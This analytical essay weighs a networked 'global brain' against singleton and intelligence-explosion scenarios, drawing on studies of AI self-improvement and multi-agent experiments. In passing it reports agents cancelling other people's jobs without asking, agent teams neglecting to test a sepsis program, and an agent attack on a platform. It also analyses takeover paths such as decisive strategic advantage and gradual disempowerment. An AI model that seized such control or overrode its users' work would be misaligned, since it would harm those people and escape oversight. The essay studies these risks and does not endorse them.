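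Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, "AI can simply build them in." Engineers could give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. "Simply" understates the difficulty, since elsewhere in the reply he allows an extra century for embodiment and the environment. That delay still fits his deadline, which is centuries away. The answer also supports part of Heylighen's argument, because an AI that needs other intelligent systems around it is no longer a stand-alone AI.

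Neither Heylighen nor Chalmers expected AI to get as far as it has with almost no body. In 2012 Heylighen wrote that stand-alone AI had made "little or no spectacular progress". This was a fair description of the previous few decades, but it soon went out of date. That autumn a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom.

By December 2026 the remark was wrong about mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent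 given a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. The model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried it on, but no human mathematician has a comparable record.

Mathematics is one of the most favorable tests for a disembodied intelligence, because a proof needs no eyes or hands. These results are therefore no evidence that a language model could become good at physical work such as plumbing. They do rule out the general claim that superhuman ability has to grow from sensory and motor contact with the world.

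Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster in 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify. So a narrower version of Heylighen's view still holds, in which a model needs an outside check on its errors but not a body, since a proof checker or software test can provide that check.

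Heylighen could also have replied with a point he had already made about IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's knowledge came from texts that millions of people had written. Today's models also rely on human writing, on a far larger scale. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's proofs. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. The model drew on both papers to solve two problems that Sauer had thought were as far apart as problems can be.

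Sauer's example can be used to support either side. The tool was his, but nobody had thought of using it there, and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also borrow tools. If learning from other people's work means that an intelligence belongs to the network, then so does Sauer's intelligence, and everybody else's. Heylighen might accept this, but then his claim that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a network would be true of any intelligence, and we could no longer use it to work out what to expect from AI.

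It seems better to distinguish how an ability was acquired from what it needs in order to work. Heylighen was right that the models could not have learned mathematics without centuries of human writing. Once they had learned it, one agent could solve an open problem in an afternoon, with help only from someone to choose the problem and others to check the answer. Watson was not evidence that a trained system could do this, since it mostly looked for answers that were already in its texts.

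### A loop that runs down

Heylighen also argued that a system which feeds only on its own output will tend to settle down rather than explode. His simplest example was pressing the square-root key on a calculator repeatedly. Starting from 100, this gives 10, then 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, with the results gradually approaching 1. Starting from a million also leads towards 1. The number 1 is called a fixed point because taking its square root leaves it unchanged.

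His other example was closer to AI. A supercompiler, which Turchin invented, is a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, and it can also rewrite itself. In Heylighen's illustration, the first pass makes it 2 times as fast, the second improves on that by a factor of 1.3 and the third by 1.1, for a total speedup of 2.86 times. If the gains keep shrinking at about that rate, the supercompiler will never be much more than three times as fast as when it started.

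These examples show that a self-improving loop *can* run down, but not that it must. Someone who presses the squaring key instead gets 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, even though the calculator is still closed. The supercompiler is also an odd stand-in for Chalmers's machines, which get better at designing. A faster supercompiler makes the same improvements in less time, so there was little reason to expect a second pass to produce many more.

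DeepMind's AlphaZero is a real case of a nearly sealed system that became superhuman. In 2017 it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to learn from, and became stronger than any human player. Heylighen's defenders can fairly reply that the rules of Go fully define the game, so a simulation of it leaves nothing out. They can add that AlphaZero's gains flattened out in the later stages of training. His argument about sealed systems is strongest for subjects where the outside world contains things that the simulation doesn't, which is most subjects but not all.

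Chalmers never answered the fixed-point examples directly. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains would reach a limit, Chalmers replied that he had stipulated a gain of at least δ at every step. This is logically correct, but the stipulation only defines which machines count as the next generation, and there may not be any. The argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. He also listed Heylighen among the sceptics who had not really engaged with his arguments. That is a little harsh, because a loop whose gains shrink towards nothing is what a failure of proportionality would look like.

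There was little evidence to test this against in 2012, but some figures from inside an AI company are now available. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents' performance varies widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing complex code for running models, and that OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development".

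A success rate that doubles in seven months doesn't look like square-root growth. But it doesn't measure δ either, if only because 46 per cent can double just once more. Epoch AI also publishes a general index of AI ability. Its leading score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type. Chalmers's argument needs steady steps like these, and the index shows them at least over this short period, but whether they are steady depends on the scale. Chalmers noted that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it doesn't.

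It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from AI's own work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever but also had much more computing power. METR (2026) says that finding out how much progress comes from AI doing AI research requires estimating the other contributions too. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he says that he could be wrong and that the data are poor. His estimate is the best current support for Heylighen's expectation that gains would shrink. It does not assume that the AI is isolated, since it concerns a company that can buy outside help.

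None of this is a closed system in Heylighen's sense. According to eWeek, humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI also buys new chips, and its models learn from human writing and from experiments on real machines. Its steady gains therefore can't refute Heylighen's claim about closed systems. But they also show that he could conclude little from that claim about AI in general, because no major AI company is trying to build a superhuman system without new people, data or hardware.

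Chalmers thought that if anything stopped the process, it would probably be a decision to stop it rather than diminishing returns. There are faint signs of such a decision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

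### Where values come from

An AI that improves itself needs some idea of what counts as better. Heylighen argued that engineers could not install suitable values, because living things acquire theirs through long experience of a complicated world, and that an isolated system would have no such experience. Chalmers called this an intriguing point and took it to mean that a lack of values could slow the intelligence explosion until it stopped. But he saw no problem for an AI in a rich environment, because the only reason Heylighen gave was that values need one.

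This is a good answer, but it conflicts with Chalmers's safety advice, which was to keep an AI in a virtual world and tell it as little as possible about people. It is hard to see how anyone could do that and also give the AI a rich environment and a human culture to grow up in. AI companies have chosen the rich environment. They train their models on much of what people have written, then have people rate the models' answers so that further training can strengthen whatever produced the good ones. Insofar as today's models have decent values, they got them from contact with humans, as Heylighen would have expected.

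Heylighen's argument also has to show that a system without humanlike values could not become very capable, and the evidence is against him. A value as thin as "find a correct proof" gives a machine plenty of direction. Chalmers leaned towards the view, which he traced to David Hume, that a system can have almost any goals, however intelligent it is. He warned that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Heylighen offered the claim that good values can't develop in isolation as a reason not to worry about isolated AI, but if the claim is true, it is a reason to worry.

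### The network's head start

Heylighen's last argument, which doesn't depend on vats, is that anything that improves a single machine also improves the web, because the web can use that machine along with billions of people and other computers. He argued that a stand-alone AI could therefore never overtake the global brain.

Chalmers doesn't discuss this in his reply, but his original paper comes close to accepting half of it. He lists, as one route to AI+, surrounding human brains with better and better technology until the combination far exceeds an unaided brain. Awret noticed how similar this is to Heylighen's scenario. Chalmers counted such combinations as artificial, so a clever enough network of people and computers could satisfy his conclusion as well as Heylighen's. They differ over how long the people would remain useful. Chalmers expected a system with a biological core to be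 "at best a first stage", since brains are slow and their design limits them.

A simple calculation shows why he might be right. Suppose people and a machine each take half of the time a job requires, and the machine becomes ten times as fast. The job now takes 55 per cent of the time it used to, so the team is less than twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The network benefits from every improvement to the machine, as Heylighen said, but it benefits less than the machine does as long as people keep their share of the work. If they hand over more of it, the network increasingly resembles the machine.

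The AI also has to be available to the rest of the web. OpenAI's 372 results came from an unreleased model, and djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with internal Claude models. The web gained something because everyone could read the proofs, but for the time being only a few firms could produce more of them.

Heylighen can still argue that the network includes those firms and their models, and so is at least as capable as they are. But this would be true even if the rest of the network added nothing. For the network to be ahead in a sense that matters, its other members have to contribute something the models can't do as well without them.

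## Does a global brain rule out a singleton?

Heylighen's reply to Chalmers never mentions singletons. It is about where superhuman intelligence would arise, whereas Bostrom's term concerns who has the final say. These are separate questions, since a single ruler can control a network and a superhuman machine can have rivals. They are easy to confuse because people tend to picture a singleton as a machine and a network as a crowd.

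### Bostrom's case for the singleton

In his essay on the singleton, Bostrom suggested that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. Part of his evidence is that people have organized into larger and larger groups, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and have since added international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in one agency for the whole world. De Rosnay and Stock saw a superorganism growing out of much the same history. The trend supports either conclusion only weakly, since empires also break up.

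Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a stronger argument. A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead is large enough for it to take control of the world. Whether an AI project gets one depends on how fast AI improves compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. With earlier strategic technologies, that gap was usually a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

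Suppose the runner-up in AI is six months behind and both projects follow the same curve. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every week, six months is 26 doublings, and the leader is 67 million times as capable. The steady progress that Epoch AI has measured looks much more like the first case.

Even a large lead may not produce a singleton. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world. Bostrom answers that human leaders hold back for reasons that may not apply to an AI. Human leaders are unsure they would win, they need other people's cooperation, and most don't want unlimited power.

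He also thought a singleton could do a lot of good. Two countries in an arms race would both be safer if they disarmed, but neither can trust the other to do it. A singleton could make both disarm. But nobody outside a singleton can correct it, so a bad one might last forever.

Bostrom used the term *collective superintelligence* for a system of many smaller minds that vastly outperforms any existing intelligence across many general fields. He doubted that the internet would become a unified intelligence by accident. He found it more plausible that engineers would spend years adding better search, software agents and rules for how the agents interact, until a final addition made the web a unified intelligence. But he considered this another way of building AI. He therefore saw a network as one place where a superintelligence might form, and he didn't think this ruled out a singleton.

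### Control without a controller

A singleton needs a single agency, which could be spread over any number of people and machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts even a set of global norms as a singleton, provided they are strong enough to be self-enforcing. His criterion is the ability to solve the world's major coordination problems.

Heylighen forecast a global consensus on values and wanted a "global immune system" to deal with threats. With both, the network would agree on its aims and stop anyone who endangered them, which would make it a singleton by Bostrom's standard even without a central authority. A dissenter whom every bank, employer and website separately refused to deal with would be about as powerless as one banned by a dictator.

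The world market is a harder case. It greatly influences what people make and where they live, but nothing in it can choose one outcome for the whole world over another, such as an end to pollution. This form of control without a controller falls outside Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but only because the market can't make such choices, and Heylighen wanted a global brain to be able to make them.

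A global brain that could act as a whole would seem to be a singleton, but it might not need to act as a whole to be intelligent. Scientists together solve problems that none of them could solve alone, and they correct one another's mistakes, yet science as a whole can't use force or prevent anyone from setting up a rival laboratory. A global brain that worked this way could be very intelligent without being in charge. But it wouldn't stop arms races, and the more problems of that kind it learned to solve, the closer it would come to being a singleton.

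*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a society of AI agents from a "coordinated hive-mind". In a society, each agent can pursue its own objective even when this conflicts with the others or with the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to finish one program together are a hive-mind. Heylighen wanted members to differ, so he was presumably hoping for a society. But conflict among the members doesn't rule out a single authority above them. A democratic world republic would be a singleton even though its citizens had conflicting objectives.

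### Can a crowd of agents outthink its best member?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), researchers connected with Google, revive the case for plural intelligence in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have worked out alone. Writing and bureaucracy then produced institutions more capable than their staff. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

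Their newest evidence comes from single models. When developers train a reasoning model purely to get answers right, its written reasoning starts to resemble a debate in which participants with different points of view question and check one another. Strengthening this pattern made models more accurate. This supports the idea that good reasoning is social in form, but it is much weaker support for a distributed future, because the whole debate takes place in one model that one company can own.

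Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. They suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI governance, quotes their view that the intelligence will lie in the rules and feedback of the "scaffold" that connects the agents. Neely replies that somebody designs the scaffold and should be accountable for it. That designer could also be well placed to control the network.

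Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offered a chance to see what happens without much of a scaffold. It had more than two million agents, which could post, comment and vote as they liked. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, asked whether this population had collective intelligence. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the results that the members achieve alone and *g* is the result of the group, their condition is

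*g* > max(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ)

So the group has to beat its best member without a hierarchy or procedure set in advance. The researchers planted agents that looked like ordinary users and posted tasks at three levels of difficulty.

The hardest level used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. On Moltbook, only 0.14 per cent of discussions reached the right answer, mainly because 98.4 per cent of posts got no comments.

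The middle level was school arithmetic, with the necessary facts scattered across several comments. Of 103 problems, 93 got no reply from Moltbook's own agents. On the other ten, agents made 12 attempts and got 11 right. At the easiest level, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, only 6 of which continued the count correctly.

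These results fit Russell's warning that numbers and connections alone don't guarantee a new kind of mind. They are weaker evidence of how well agents reason together, because most of the agents never tried. Only 35 of the hard questions drew any comments. The discussions got three of those right, compared with five for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude, but the sample is too small to prove much. Moltbook also lacked the human members that Heylighen's global brain would have, and it had nothing like the rules he and Bollen designed to improve a network's links.

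Agents that talk to one another can still do worse than a single agent. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which four agents had to reach a decision. The evidence available to all four pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was almost always right. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, so this weakness may not be permanent.

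Ramez Naam, who doubted that self-improving AI would take off, is also sceptical about large groups of agents. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems runs out quickly. The best counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved in 2026 with many agents working together. But those agents worked for one company on one problem. Their success is good evidence for collective intelligence but not for distributed power, since a singleton could use such a swarm just as easily.

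The two routes to superintelligence can also be combined. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four ways to get from AGI to something far beyond it: larger models and more data, new kinds of technology, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. Goertzel is already trying to combine the last two. His *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposes starting with a "hive" of agents, measuring its strengths and weaknesses, adding a new mechanism, and repeating the process under human guidance. If this worked, the intelligence explosion would happen within a network of agents.

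### Are many agents safer than one?

The simplest argument for a distributed outcome is that nobody can abuse a position of control if nobody holds one, but this leaves out the harm a group can do without anyone intending it. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked an outside platform.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people and have to share something. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers' agents compete to get their work into a release before a deadline, patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange a group order or booking. In each setting, the paper compares a single coordinator that serves everybody with a team of agents, one per person, that can talk to one another.

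The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings. With the personal assistants, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the other three settings. The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a percentage of the best possible plan's value. The third shows the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

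| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Larger teams were also more passive. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank others' jobs without asking, between four and seven times per run on average. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't, so greater efficiency usually came with less freedom for the jobs' owners.

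The teams improved a lot with the right help. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when a leader ranked jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. For the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they all knew the order of priority. This supports Heylighen's view that shared rules could replace much of what a controller does. But here the researchers wrote the rules, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that in an open network there may be no one to write them.

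The coordinator had two advantages that a real singleton might not have. It served at most a few dozen people, so it could keep track of all their requests. Heylighen's argument from Ashby's law is about whole societies. The coordinator also had no interests of its own, while a singleton with the same abilities might use them only for its owner.

Sharing a goal doesn't solve the problem either. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software task either to one agent or to a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of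 the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases, which could cause deaths, and exceeding the budget.

Teams gave up more lives than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how safe or capable its members are.

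Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to someone else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they noticed. Those three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety document together with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole, with authority to change anyone's work.

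The study covered only Claude models, and a global brain would include far more than nine agents. Still, the remedy is a small amount of central control, and the team needed it even though all its members had the same goal.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of a distributed system gradually, without a coup or a power-seeking AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions have less reason to do what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, could ignore its citizens, much as some oil states do now. An institution that depends less on people can also make others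 less responsive to them, as when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying the government.

The argument is especially awkward for Heylighen, because his theory supplies the mechanism. Competition keeps removing friction, including slow, expensive humans in the middle of a process. A network could become more intelligent by his standards while its human members mattered less and less. Voters could still prevent this by taxing AI companies or reserving some decisions for people. But they would have to act while they still had the power to do so, and a country that restrained its own companies might fall behind one that didn't. Bostrom thought a singleton could solve this kind of coordination problem.

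Goertzel, a founder of the Global Brain Group, once proposed studying a singleton. In the journal issue that carried Heylighen's reply to Chalmers, he described an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of many robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies, including more advanced AI, until people understood them better. Its design would stop it from rapidly making itself more intelligent, and it would have to hand over power within 200 years.

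Chalmers's argument is a serious objection to the plan. The nanny would be an AI+, and he expected AI+ to lead to AI++ within decades. Anyone who could build a nanny would therefore be close to building the AI++ it was supposed to prevent, and the nanny would have to stop all of them for as long as two centuries. Its makers would also have to get its values right the first time, and if they knew how to do that reliably, they would have much less need for a nanny.

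Evans and colleagues would rather have AI systems check one another, as the branches of a government do. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could examine the risk assessments that another branch's AI produces. They call this "institutional alignment" and compare it to a courtroom, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. The success of the safety lead in the sepsis test gives the idea some support. But AI systems with different roles may well run on the same model, which would weaken the check, just as a court would be a weak check if one person served as the judge and both lawyers.

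*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests why that matters. It describes a task in which a group of nine agents could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, agents running a model called Sol tended to react in the same way. In 17 of 24 groups all nine chose A, and no group finished all eight jobs. When the members of each group saw different numbers, the overall share of requests going to A hardly changed, but nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs. Variety helped, as Heylighen would have predicted. But it came from the instructions, so agents running the same model can vary somewhat if someone gives them different instructions.

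Many of Moltbook's two million agents ran on the same underlying models. Li and colleagues name GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the most common. An agent's owner can choose its name and tasks, but OpenAI or Anthropic decides how the model behaves and can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Lee and colleagues say that automated trading programs form a society of the firms that run them, because the programs only carry out the firms' strategies. The comparison with AI agents is close, although AI agents have more freedom than trading programs.

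A network like this isn't a singleton while several companies compete and governments can overrule them. It could become one without any visible change to the network if one company gained the kind of lead Bostrom described, or if the few leading companies began to act together. The other members would keep some independence only if they could switch to a different model or run their own.
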